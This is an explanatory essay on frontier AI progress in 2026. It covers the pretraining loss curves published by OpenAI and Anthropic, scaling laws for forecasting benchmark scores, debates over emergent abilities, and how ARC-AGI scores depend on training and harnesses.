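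Until November 2026, outsiders could test these laws only on small or old models, because leading developers kept their losses secret. Then Pachocki published OpenAI's, acknowledging that this gave competitors a clearer view of the company, because he wanted developers to adopt shared safety limits based on loss. OpenAI measured the losses on a fixed set of code from its own codebase. The table combines the company's rounded figures, reported in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), with values that the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 took from the chart for its article *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

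| OpenAI model | Loss on internal code |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 |
| o3 | 0.902 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 |

A model with a loss of 0.99 gives the correct token a probability of about 37%, taking the geometric mean across tokens, and one with a loss of 0.732 gives it about 48%.

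METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the series two days later. Cotra and Denain, with their colleague Tom Cunningham, left out the unreleased model, fitted two straight lines to the rest, and estimated from the data where the lines met. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. That ratio is imprecise, and 机器之心 gives METR's range as roughly 4 to 10. But the drop from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra took about a year and a half, and at the earlier rate it would have taken more than six years.

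On December 4, Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, responded "in kind" by publishing the losses of the company's Claude models.

| Anthropic model | Date | Loss on Anthropic's test text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
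| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), citing Kaplan's article, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own data and in their own units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. Anthropic's loss figures are about a third of OpenAI's, but this doesn't mean Claude predicts better.

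Anthropic's and OpenAI's loss curves differ in shape more than the headlines suggest. 机器之心 describes Anthropic's curve as plunging in 2026. Its loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, then by about 0.043 a year from Mythos Preview to the unreleased November model. These are rough rates based only on the end points, but they suggest that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed, even with its best unreleased model included. OpenAI's progress sped up about sevenfold without including an unreleased model.

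### Is the break real?

Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph comes from how the company measured loss. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but allows that it is possible, since OpenAI admits that it has little held-out data. The blog also mentions a worry that the graph may not correct for GPT-4o's new tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens.

Changing the tokenizer can change a model's average loss per token even if the model predicts the text equally well. Suppose a model's total loss on a file is 900. If the tokenizer splits the file into 1,000 tokens, the average is 0.90. A tokenizer with longer tokens might split it into 950, which would raise the average to about 0.95. OpenAI's newer tokenizer has a vocabulary about twice as large, so it tends to produce longer tokens. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, the graph understates the improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-4o,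 and progress before 2026 was faster than it looks. The ratio of seven would then be smaller. But OpenAI switched tokenizers in 2024, so the switch can't have caused a drop in 2026.

The small size of the test set is a lesser problem because every model was scored on the same code, so an unusually hard file raises all the losses together and leaves the differences mostly intact. The bigger problem is that the test consists only of code. Raschka expects some pretraining gains to come from working out how much code to put in the training mix, and a model trained on more code would do better on this test without necessarily predicting legal judgments or novels any better. Minor training choices can also shift the measured loss. According to 机器之心, Kaplan notes that developers can raise it without weakening the finished model by changing how they reduce the learning rate late in training, or by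 adding other training objectives.

Still, OpenAI doesn't seem to have picked the measure to flatter its latest models. It judged an earlier model, GPT-4.5, by its loss on internal code kept out of training, according to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*. Anthropic's loss, measured on different text, also fell faster in 2026. Measurement problems could plausibly explain part of the sevenfold change, but not the whole fall.

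### What made loss fall faster?

Larger training runs are the obvious possible explanation for the drop in loss. OpenAI's chart leaves out compute, but the Chinchilla exponents can be used to estimate how much more would be needed. If the floor on OpenAI's code were 0.5, an invented figure, the loss above it would have fallen from 0.40 for o3 to 0.26 for GPT-6.2 Astra, which would take 11 to 17 times as much compute with unchanged methods. If the floor were 0.6, it would take 34 to 60 times as much. After a period without larger runs, the smaller increase is easy to believe, but the larger one is much harder to believe. The exponents come from web text and might not hold for code.

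The evidence about Anthropic is better, and it suggests that progress there has not depended mainly on size. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect and another author of the 2020 study, said in December that most Claude models released in 2026 had each used less than 10^26 FLOP, and in many cases far less. These include models that led the field. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan attributes this to algorithms improving so quickly that the compute used in a single run no longer indicates much about a model's ability. He adds that compute may still be a developer's most important resource, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it. Scaling at Anthropic therefore increasingly means using compute to find a better training recipe before the final run.

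Patel and Han measured how much better training recipes and data help at small scale. They took one published recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on combinations of them, using up to 10^19 FLOP, about 60,000 times less than Chinchilla. They could not compare losses fairly because the models had learned from different text, so they compared scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The better data of 2025 improved scores as much as a 12-fold increase in compute would, and the better recipes improved them as much as a 3.7-fold increase. The gains were mostly independent, so together they equal about a 44-fold increase in compute over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

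Patel and Han give good reasons to expect different numbers at the frontier. They point out that careful filtering matters most for small networks, which have no spare capacity for junk data. They also think newer designs were valuable mainly because they made huge runs possible, for instance by keeping training stable, and a small experiment can't measure that benefit. But nothing in their results suggests that methods normally improve fast enough to produce a sevenfold acceleration within a few months.

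The simplest explanation for OpenAI's jump is a backlog of improvements. *gw's Shortform* (2026), replying to METR, argues that public information largely accounts for the jump. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. That date is almost exactly when the two lines meet. By gw's estimate, five or six months passed between Spud and the pretraining of GPT-6.2 Astra, and outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three to four months. That leaves time for OpenAI to fix its problems, apply the accumulated improvements, and use its idle computing capacity in a few overlapping steps. gw doesn't insist that this is true, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat and faults METR for leaving it out.

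OpenAI's fall in loss from 0.90 to 0.76 is roughly consistent with two years of progress at recent rates. Frontier compute grows by a factor of 25 in two years, and improvement at Patel and Han's rate adds a factor of about 3.5. Together they are equivalent to nearly 90 times the compute, enough to halve the excess loss with the original Chinchilla constants. OpenAI's fall would be a halving if the floor were 0.62, and less than a halving if the floor were lower. The true floor is unknown, but Pachocki writes that OpenAI may reach 0.68 to 0.70, so he presumably thinks the floor is below that range.

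A backlog at one company would also explain why OpenAI's curve bent much more sharply than Anthropic's, but not why Anthropic's bent at all.

AI help with research could have affected both companies. This explanation has the largest consequences, because better AI could speed up the research that produces still better AI. But the timing doesn't fit well with it causing OpenAI's break. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (Grendel1209, 2026) summarizes figures that OpenAI published in November. OpenAI researchers' use of AI coding tools had risen by about 900% since July, but loss had already started falling faster in February. Better pretraining methods mostly come from running experiments, and the number of experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off. AI may well have helped with particular improvements, but these figures give little reason to think it caused most of the break.

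If a backlog is the main cause of the faster fall in OpenAI's loss, the fall should slow again in 2027 once the company has caught up. If AI research assistance is the main cause, the fall should continue at the new rate or speed up. In November, the loss of OpenAI's unreleased model was already 0.029 below that of GPT-6.2 Astra, which is more than the whole improvement from GPT-4 to o3. Any backlog therefore hadn't run out by then, but nine months is too short to tell which explanation is right.

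### Had pretraining stalled?

In November 2024, Reuters reported Ilya Sutskever's view that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued, and many commentators said the same through 2025. This was largely true of the models OpenAI was releasing. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, GPT-5.2 had barely stronger pretraining than GPT-4, a model nearly three years older, and only GPT-4.5 stood out in between. At Anthropic, three Sonnet models in a row had the same loss.

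The claim was wrong if it meant that prediction had reached a limit. OpenAI made GPT-4.5 larger, and it predicted better than other models released around the same time. GPT-4o, released in 2024, had a loss of 0.904. An OpenAI model has since reached 0.732 on the same code, so at least 0.17 of GPT-4o's loss was reducible. These results favor the view Raschka repeated through 2025, that pretraining was merely boring.

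Pretraining is only one stage of training, so a flat loss curve and disappointing pretrained models did not show that AI progress as a whole had slowed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares several possible trends on four measures of capability. On three of the measures, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models, during much of the period when OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed.

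The second claim in the chain therefore holds, but in a weaker form than the usual one. Loss has kept falling, with one long pause at OpenAI, and there is no sign of a floor yet. But the published curves can't confirm that growing inputs cause this decline at the rate the Chinchilla formula predicts. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has matched its losses to the compute, parameters and data behind them, and Anthropic's best results in 2026 came largely from runs smaller than many outsiders had assumed.

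## Can reasoning performance be predicted from loss or compute?

A forecast of loss is useful here only if someone can turn it into a forecast of scores on reasoning tests. Researchers predict these scores in two ways. The two-stage method predicts loss from compute, then the score from loss. The direct method predicts the score from compute without using loss.

### From compute to a test score

The first stage of the two-stage method is a scaling law like Chinchilla's. For models that split their compute efficiently between parameters and data, it simplifies to L = E + K/C^γ, where K and γ are constants fitted to past runs. For the second stage, researchers fit another curve to the scores of small models. According to Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, the score y in the best case is a straight-line function of the exponential of the loss:

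y = a·e^(cL) + b

The constants differ from test to test, and a is negative, so that the score rises as the loss falls.

With the invented constants a = −0.1, b = 1.2 and c = 1, Gopher's predicted loss of 1.99 gives a score of 47%, and Chinchilla's 1.94 gives 50%. On MMLU, a real multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla beat Gopher by more than seven points, so a small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in score. In this example, a forecaster who predicts a loss 0.05 too low will overstate the score by three or four points, not counting any error from the second curve.

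Loss is a useful intermediate step in predicting performance because its relationship to scores holds across different kinds of model. Lourie and colleagues cite several studies in which two models with the same loss tended to get the same scores, even when one was larger and the other was trained on more text.

A team at Apple thinks the detour costs more than it gains, because errors from the two stages compound. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, propose a direct law instead:

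−ln Q = A/C^α

Q is accuracy, rescaled so that random guessing counts as zero, and each test has its own A and α.

### Why test scores level off

Apple's formula also shows why a flattening benchmark score is weak evidence. The table uses α = 0.3 and sets A so that accuracy starts at 5%.

| Compute | −ln Q | Accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 5% | |
| 10 | 1.50 | 22% | 17 |
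| 100 | 0.75 | 47% | 25 |
| 1,000 | 0.38 | 69% | 21 |
| 10,000 | 0.19 | 83% | 14 |
| 100,000 | 0.09 | 91% | 8 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 4 |

Each tenfold increase in compute halves −ln Q throughout the table, so improvement by that measure never slows. Accuracy still follows an S-curve because it can't exceed 100%. Someone who saw only the last three rows might conclude that scaling had stopped helping, even though each step still removed half of the remaining errors.

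A score that levels off near the top of a test doesn't show whether the model's ability is still rising or has stopped growing. It mostly means that the test has become too easy to tell the difference. Scores on some tests level off well short of 100% because the answer keys contain mistakes, and Krajewski and colleagues give a version of their law with a lower ceiling for such cases.

Epoch AI built its Capabilities Index (ECI) to get around this problem by joining easy and hard tests into one scale. It borrows a method from educational testing, in which examiners estimate the ability of students who sat different exams. Each model gets one number for its capability, c. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, d, and a slope, s, that measures how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI then looks for the values that best reproduce all the known scores through

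score = 1/(1 + e^(−s(c − d)))

and stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. On an invented benchmark with difficulty 140 and slope 0.1, a model at 127 would score 21% and a model at 149 would score 71%.

Under the formula, each additional point on the index multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor, e^s, where s is the benchmark's slope. At a slope of 0.1, the frontier's gain of 14 points a year would multiply those odds by about four each year. But the even spacing of points comes from the choice of a logistic curve, and a different curve would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others. The index also gives each model only one number, so it can't show whether a model has improved only at coding.

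### An early forecast

Lukas Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (December 2020) was one of the first serious attempts at this kind of forecast. OpenAI had published benchmark scores for eight versions of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Finnveden plotted the scores against loss, fitted straight lines and logistic curves, and used Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law to estimate how much compute each lower loss would take. The choice of curve matters most near 100%. A straight line reaches 100% at some loss and then exceeds it, which is impossible, while a logistic curve flattens, which implies that the last few points take far more compute.

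He found that GPT-3 performed about as well on the benchmarks as its smaller versions had suggested it would. Near-perfect performance seemed to require at least 1,000 times as much compute, and he would have been somewhat surprised if 100 times had been enough. He thought that simply scaling up would more likely than not reach it with 100,000 to 1,000,000 times as much.

Finnveden added Google's PaLM to his graph in 2022, and PaLM 2 and GPT-4 in 2023. GPT-4 is the more informative test of the compute forecast because, by outside estimates, it was trained with roughly 70 times as much compute as GPT-3. GPT-4 scored 95% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a short description, up from 79% for GPT-3 and about the same as people. On the ARC-Challenge science questions (unrelated to Chollet's ARC), the score rose from 52% to 96%. On WinoGrande, a test of identifying what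 pronouns refer to, it rose only from 78% to 88%.

The benchmark scores kept rising, as the extrapolation predicted, but two of these three came close to their ceilings with much less compute than he expected. The least reliable step was probably predicting loss from compute. Kaplan's law described a way of training that used compute inefficiently, and developers soon found better ones. Improved data and training after pretraining also helped, and some of the test questions may have been in the later models' training text.

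### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Forecasting reasoning performance from loss or compute assumes that small models already show the start of the trend. Jason Wei and colleagues challenged this assumption in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores. In arithmetic, for example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, when scores rose sharply. If reasoning works this way, flat scores among small models don't show whether larger ones will improve.

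Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the sudden jumps in performance come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a problem takes ten independent steps and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. A model that gets each step right with probability p then scores p^10 on average.

| Accuracy on each step | Score on the whole problem |
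|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

When a task takes many steps and only a fully correct answer counts, gradual improvement can look sudden. A model whose accuracy on each step rises from 50% to 70% seems to have learned almost nothing, but when its accuracy then rises from 80% to 95%, it seems to have acquired a new ability. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules that give no partial credit. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct string of digits, the improvement became gradual.

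Apple's law also leads to this conclusion. If success on one step follows −ln Q = A/C^α, success on all ten of ten independent steps follows the same law with A ten times as large. The ten-step curve is therefore the single-step curve shifted right by a factor of 10^(1/α) in compute, so with α = 0.3, reaching any given accuracy takes about 2,000 times as much compute. Real models don't make independent mistakes, and a reasoning model can correct a bad step, so the real shift could be much smaller.

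Scoring doesn't explain every sudden improvement, however. On MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, researchers still see a sudden rise when they replace right-or-wrong marking with the probability the model gives to the correct answer. Lourie and colleagues also note that some breakthroughs remain when the metric changes. Du (2024) defines emergence by loss instead of model size, calling an ability emergent if models lack it above a certain loss and have it below. On that definition, lowering the loss further can bring abilities that no earlier model had, and we can't predict all of them from earlier models' scores.

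Even where Schaeffer and colleagues are right, their explanation is easier to apply after a result than before it. To forecast the score on a ten-step task, you need to know that there are ten steps and be able to measure progress on one of them. That's easy for long addition. But broad abstract reasoning is largely about problems like the unsolved ones in mathematics, where nobody knows how many steps a proof takes, or what a partly correct one looks like, until somebody has found it.

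### How reliable are the fitted curves?

Lourie and colleagues checked how often the second stage of the two-stage method works by re-examining 46 tasks from an earlier study, which had reported that scores follow loss predictably. Scores rose smoothly enough to fit a simple curve on only 18 of the tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores fell as the models got better at prediction, rose and then fell, were too noisy to show a pattern, showed no trend, or stayed flat before a sudden rise.

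They also found that the relationship between loss and test performance could depend on the text used to measure loss. They compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. When they measured loss on C4, the two sets of models followed the same curve on HellaSwag. When they measured it on computer code, the models trained on C4 seemed much better for a given loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, switching from C4 to code reversed which collection looked better. This makes OpenAI's published losses harder to interpret, because they come from code alone.

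Whether a study finds a trend also depends on how it sets up the test and which models it compares. In one study, CommonsenseQA scores rose steadily as loss fell, but in another, which used fewer answer choices, they fluctuated. One study showed no trend on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but only because its models were too similar in loss for a trend to be visible.

The Apple results look much more encouraging. Krajewski and colleagues trained 130 models, the largest with 17 billion parameters and 350 billion training tokens, and scored them on twelve popular benchmarks. They fitted their law to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and used it to predict the accuracy of runs up to 6.7 times as large. The predictions were off by 2.0 percentage points on average.

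They compared this with a broken neural scaling law, a more flexible formula from Caballero and colleagues (2023) that joins power laws with different slopes, so the trend can change partway. It has six constants to fit instead of two, and its predictions were off by 2.5 points on average. Each formula was more accurate on six of the twelve benchmarks, so the simple law's advantage is modest, but the four extra constants did not improve accuracy overall.

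These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. The Apple team fitted the law only to runs that scored at least five points above random guessing, because lower scores were too noisy. This excludes the range where scores are most likely to look trendless or about to jump. The team also controlled everything about the training, whereas Lourie and colleagues object largely that curves change when such details change. The two papers suggest that accuracy is fairly predictable for one training recipe once a model performs clearly above chance on a task, but neither gives a way to predict when a model will reach that point.

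The Apple evidence is weaker for reasoning. The largest average error, 5.6 points, was on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. A tenth of the training text came from a collection of worked mathematics, so the same curve may not hold for a kind of reasoning missing from the training text. The range is also short, because frontier training compute has recently grown fivefold a year, and at that rate a factor of 6.7 covers about 14 months. Grok 4's training compute was more than 10,000 times that of Apple's largest runs.

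Forecasts across large increases in compute have sometimes worked. Before finishing GPT-4, OpenAI predicted its average performance on a set of coding problems from models trained with about 1,000 times less compute. Krajewski and colleagues note that success on individual problems did not always rise steadily, even though the average did. This is one reason to trust forecasts of average performance more than forecasts that a model will solve a particular problem.

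*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto, 2024) uses the test scores of about 100 public models instead of training new ones. A few underlying factors explained most of the differences between the models. Within one family, such as the different sizes of Llama, these factors rose steadily with the logarithm of compute, though some families got more out of their compute than others. Plotted against the factors, several supposedly emergent abilities followed smooth S-curves, and GPT-4's performance as an agent could be predicted from its scores on simpler tests. These results are good evidence that scores on different tests rise together, but weaker evidence about future models, because a forecaster still has to guess how efficiently the next family will use compute.

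### Matching abilities to OpenAI's losses

In November 2026, Pachocki linked levels of loss to abilities rather than test scores. He associates a loss of about 0.91, which GPT-4 reached on OpenAI's code, with written reasoning becoming useful, and a loss of about 0.76 with new results in mathematics. According to overfeed.news, he also expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70.

Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, complained that nobody had predicted which abilities would fall where on that axis. The criticism is fair, because anyone can label a curve after seeing what the models on it can do. Calling the next stretch "transformative" doesn't help much, since many different outcomes would count. A real test would require someone to name a benchmark, a score and a loss before the model exists.

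OpenAI's own models also fit the pairing poorly. The scores below are from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, as 机器之心 gives them.

| OpenAI model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o and o3 had practically the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher. On the invented benchmark above, a gap of that size corresponds to the difference between 21% and 71%. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower.

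Claude models show the same thing. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had equal losses but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. Among stronger models, the one with the higher loss sometimes scores slightly higher. An internal Anthropic model from August 2026 had a loss of 0.238 and scored 175.8, while Claude Opus 5.5 had a loss of 0.243 and scored 177.4.

The loss of 0.91 therefore looks more like a prerequisite for useful written reasoning than the point at which it appears. GPT-4 reached that level in early 2023, but OpenAI didn't release its first reasoning model, o1, until September 2024. According to Faisal, Kaplan similarly thinks loss tends to indicate the least a model can do, but not the most.

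Ivanov's study of downloadable reasoning models is the best attempt so far to separate the two influences. He took 19 models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and measured the loss of each one's pretrained base model on text newer than its training data, correcting for differences between tokenizers. A formula using only loss and release date accounted for 90% of the variation in ECI scores. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0), compared with 13.3 points a year at the frontier of downloadable reasoning models.

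The release date is a proxy for everything developers learned outside pretraining, such as better reinforcement learning. So the third claim in the chain still holds, but it needs release date as a second variable. Among models with the same release date, lower loss went with higher scores, and he got much the same result whether he measured loss on code, web text or a mixture. That partly eases the worry about OpenAI's choice of code, but 19 models is a small sample, and the leading companies' models may behave differently.

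### Why capability scores did not jump in 2026

If loss helps determine capability, the steep fall in OpenAI's loss from early 2026 should have pushed its models' capability scores above trend. METR found no such break in the ECI or in its own capability index, the MCI. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the MCI's method.

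*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that the blogger nostalgebraist began in 2024, notes that the slope of the frontier's ECI roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and that OpenAI's models produced this acceleration. OpenAI's capability scores therefore began rising faster while its loss was flat, and stayed on trend when its loss later dropped sharply.

METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggested an explanation in a December 5 research note, which METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), they hypothesize that models differ both in how well the pretrained network predicts text and in how effectively the finished model uses additional output tokens, for instance to try an approach and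 start again if it fails. Both the ECI and the MCI allow models to use output tokens flexibly, so progress in either area raises the score.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the index rises by 14 points every year. Before 2026, lower loss contributes 2 of those points and better use of tokens contributes 12. Afterwards, lower loss contributes 9 and better use of tokens contributes 5. The index keeps rising in a straight line even though the loss curve has bent sharply. The hypothesis is awkward because it requires progress in using tokens to slow down at about the time pretraining speeds up, and by a similar amount. This could be a coincidence, or it could happen if OpenAI moved researchers and computing power from reinforcement learning back to pretraining.

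The two factors may also interact. Krajewski and colleagues studied coding problems on which a model gets k attempts and passes if any attempt works. The negative logarithm of the pass rate fell as a power of k, and it fell faster for models with more training compute, so additional output helped those models more. The experiment used small models and repeated attempts, which are a much cruder use of tokens than a long chain of reasoning.

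Giving every model the same small allowance of output tokens could test METR's hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, OpenAI's scores under that limit should have risen slowly through 2025 and jumped in 2026. The nearest evidence comes from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which a model has five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML when reasoning models arrived, although progress on its other three measures sped up. That fits the hypothesis, but WeirdML has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so Epoch AI could easily have missed a change. WeirdML also limits only the number of attempts, not how long a model can reason before each one.

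## How well do language models now reason abstractly, and how broadly?

A composite score like the ECI can't show whether better performance on reasoning tasks amounts to broad abstract reasoning, the fourth claim in the chain, because it combines many tests, including some in subjects that developers train for heavily. Chollet built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to isolate one part of the ability, finding the rule behind an unfamiliar problem from a few examples. Every ARC problem involves shapes on a grid, so judging how broadly models reason requires other evidence.

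### A puzzle designed to make memory useless

An ARC puzzle consists of a few pairs of colored grids. The solver has to work out what turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then make the same change to a new grid. Language models usually receive the grids as numbers, one for each color, with 0 for the background. Here is one pair from an invented puzzle:

```
input        output
0 3 3 0      0 0 0 0
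0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0
5 5 5 0      5 5 5 0
0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0
0 0 2 0      0 0 0 0
```

A person who sees this in color will notice three objects, one above another, and see that only the middle one remains. After two more pairs with other shapes and colors, most people would be sure that the rule is to remove the top and bottom objects.

Chollet designed his test so that memorized solutions would not help. Each puzzle has its own rule and comes with only a handful of examples, too few for the statistical learning that neural networks do well. The puzzles require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea of an object, counting and simple geometry. Official scores come from puzzles that developers can't see. In terms of Chollet's definition of intelligence, the test keeps priors and experience low, so a high score should reflect generalization.

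### The scores since 2020

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, has published two harder versions, and its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the history of all three. People need about 30 seconds for a puzzle from the original, now called ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the colored grids but uses rules with several steps, and people need about five minutes. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to find out how a game works and what counts as winning by trying things.

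The GPT-3 and GPT-4o scores below come from Chollet's December 2024 announcement of the o3 result, and o3's 3% comes from *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, 2025). The September 2026 scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026). The November scores come from the blog Don't Worry About the Vase.

| Date | Test | Model | Score |
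|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-3 | 0% |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | o3 (preview) | 76% at low effort, 88% at high effort |
| May 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | o3 | 3% |
| November 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% on the standard setup, 99.9% on an adapted one |
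| November 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% on the standard setup, 100% on an adapted one |
| November 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% on the standard setup |

GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3, as TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported. Eight months earlier, no leading model had reached 1%.

People averaged 64% on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, which are somewhat easier than the private ones. For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation tested more than 400 untrained people to make sure that every puzzle was solvable. For ARC-AGI-3, ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them finished. So when the foundation writes that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that a group of people can do so between them, and one person who played every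 game would probably finish fewer.

ARC-AGI-3 also counts moves. If a good human player needs h moves for a level and the model needs a, the model scores roughly (h/a)² on that level, so a model that uses twice as many moves as the person scores 25%. Later levels count for more. A score of 62.7% could therefore mean that a model finished every level with about 26% more moves than a person, or that it played as efficiently as a person but failed more than a third of the games.

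The foundation stops a model after about five times as many moves as a human takes, so a model that finished every level at that limit would still score about 4%. In the launch results, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, which means it finished very few levels.

### What produced the gains?

Larger pretraining runs explain little of the progress on ARC-AGI-1. Four years of scaling, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, raised the score by five points. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the newest pretrained networks still did poorly in March 2026 when they had to answer without reasoning first. GPT-4o and o3 also predict OpenAI's code about equally well, according to the company's loss figures, but GPT-4o scored 5% on ARC-AGI-1 and the o3 preview scored at least 76%.

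Pretraining may have mattered more for ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's models improved on it in the same months of 2026 that their loss fell steeply. But other things also changed in those months, and no published experiment separates their effects from that of pretraining.

Reinforcement learning and inference compute better explain the breakthrough in 2024. Reinforcement learning had trained o3 to reason in writing, which lets a model propose a rule, check it against the examples, and drop it if it fails. ARC puzzles suit this method unusually well because the examples show whether a rule works. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of attempts at the test, finds the same loop of proposing, checking and refining in the best competition entries of 2025. Using more compute to answer also helped, though by Chollet's account the high-effort version of o3 used about 172 times as much compute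 as the low-effort one to score 12 points higher.

Practice also helped, although ARC was designed to make practice useless. Chollet disclosed at the time that the o3 preview had trained on some of the public ARC puzzles. Developers can go much further by having a model invent and solve similar puzzles, checking the solutions with a program, and training the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, most private puzzles will resemble something from training. The foundation thinks this has happened with leading models, whether or not developers intended it. Its evidence includes a run in which Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched the number 3 to green and 6 to magenta in its written reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor its color code. This is good evidence that the model had seen a lot of ARC material, but it doesn't show how much that familiarity affected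 its score.

The foundation's own competition shows how far specialized training can go. NVIDIA's team won in 2025 with 24% on ARC-AGI-2, using a small 4-billion-parameter network and artificially generated puzzles. On December 4, 2026, the foundation announced that four teams had passed 85%, with a best score of 91.25% (Faisal, 2026, in *ARC Prize 2026*). All the winning programs can run offline. GPT-6.2 Astra can do many things that those programs presumably can't, but ARC-AGI-2 scores no longer reflect that difference.

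A model's performance on ARC-AGI-3 depends heavily on the harness, the software that shows the model each frame, passes on its moves, and determines what it can remember. In the foundation's standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports results from a harness that instead kept GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning from earlier turns and condensed the history as it grew. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the standard harness.

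GPT-6 Astra deserves more credit for its near-perfect score than it gets in the headline of Constantin's article, which attributes the score to the harness. Letting a model remember its own reasoning gives it no hints about a game, and human players are allowed to remember theirs. Even on the standard harness, the best score rose from 0.5% in March to 62.7% in September. The foundation has a stronger case against harnesses that researchers design around particular games. One from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on the game TR87 but left it at 0% on another, BP35.

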